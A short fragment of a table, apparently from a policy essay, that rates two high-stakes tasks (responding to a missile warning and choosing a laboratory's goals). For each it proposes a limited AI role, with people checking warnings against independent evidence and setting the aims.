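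| Responding to a missile warning | No | Minutes | Very hard | Detecting threats faster, with competitive pressure to automate the response | Giving a warning that people check against independent evidence |
| Choosing a laboratory's goals | Partly | Months | Very hard | Proposing goals, and choosing sub-goals under aims that people set | Proposing goals only |
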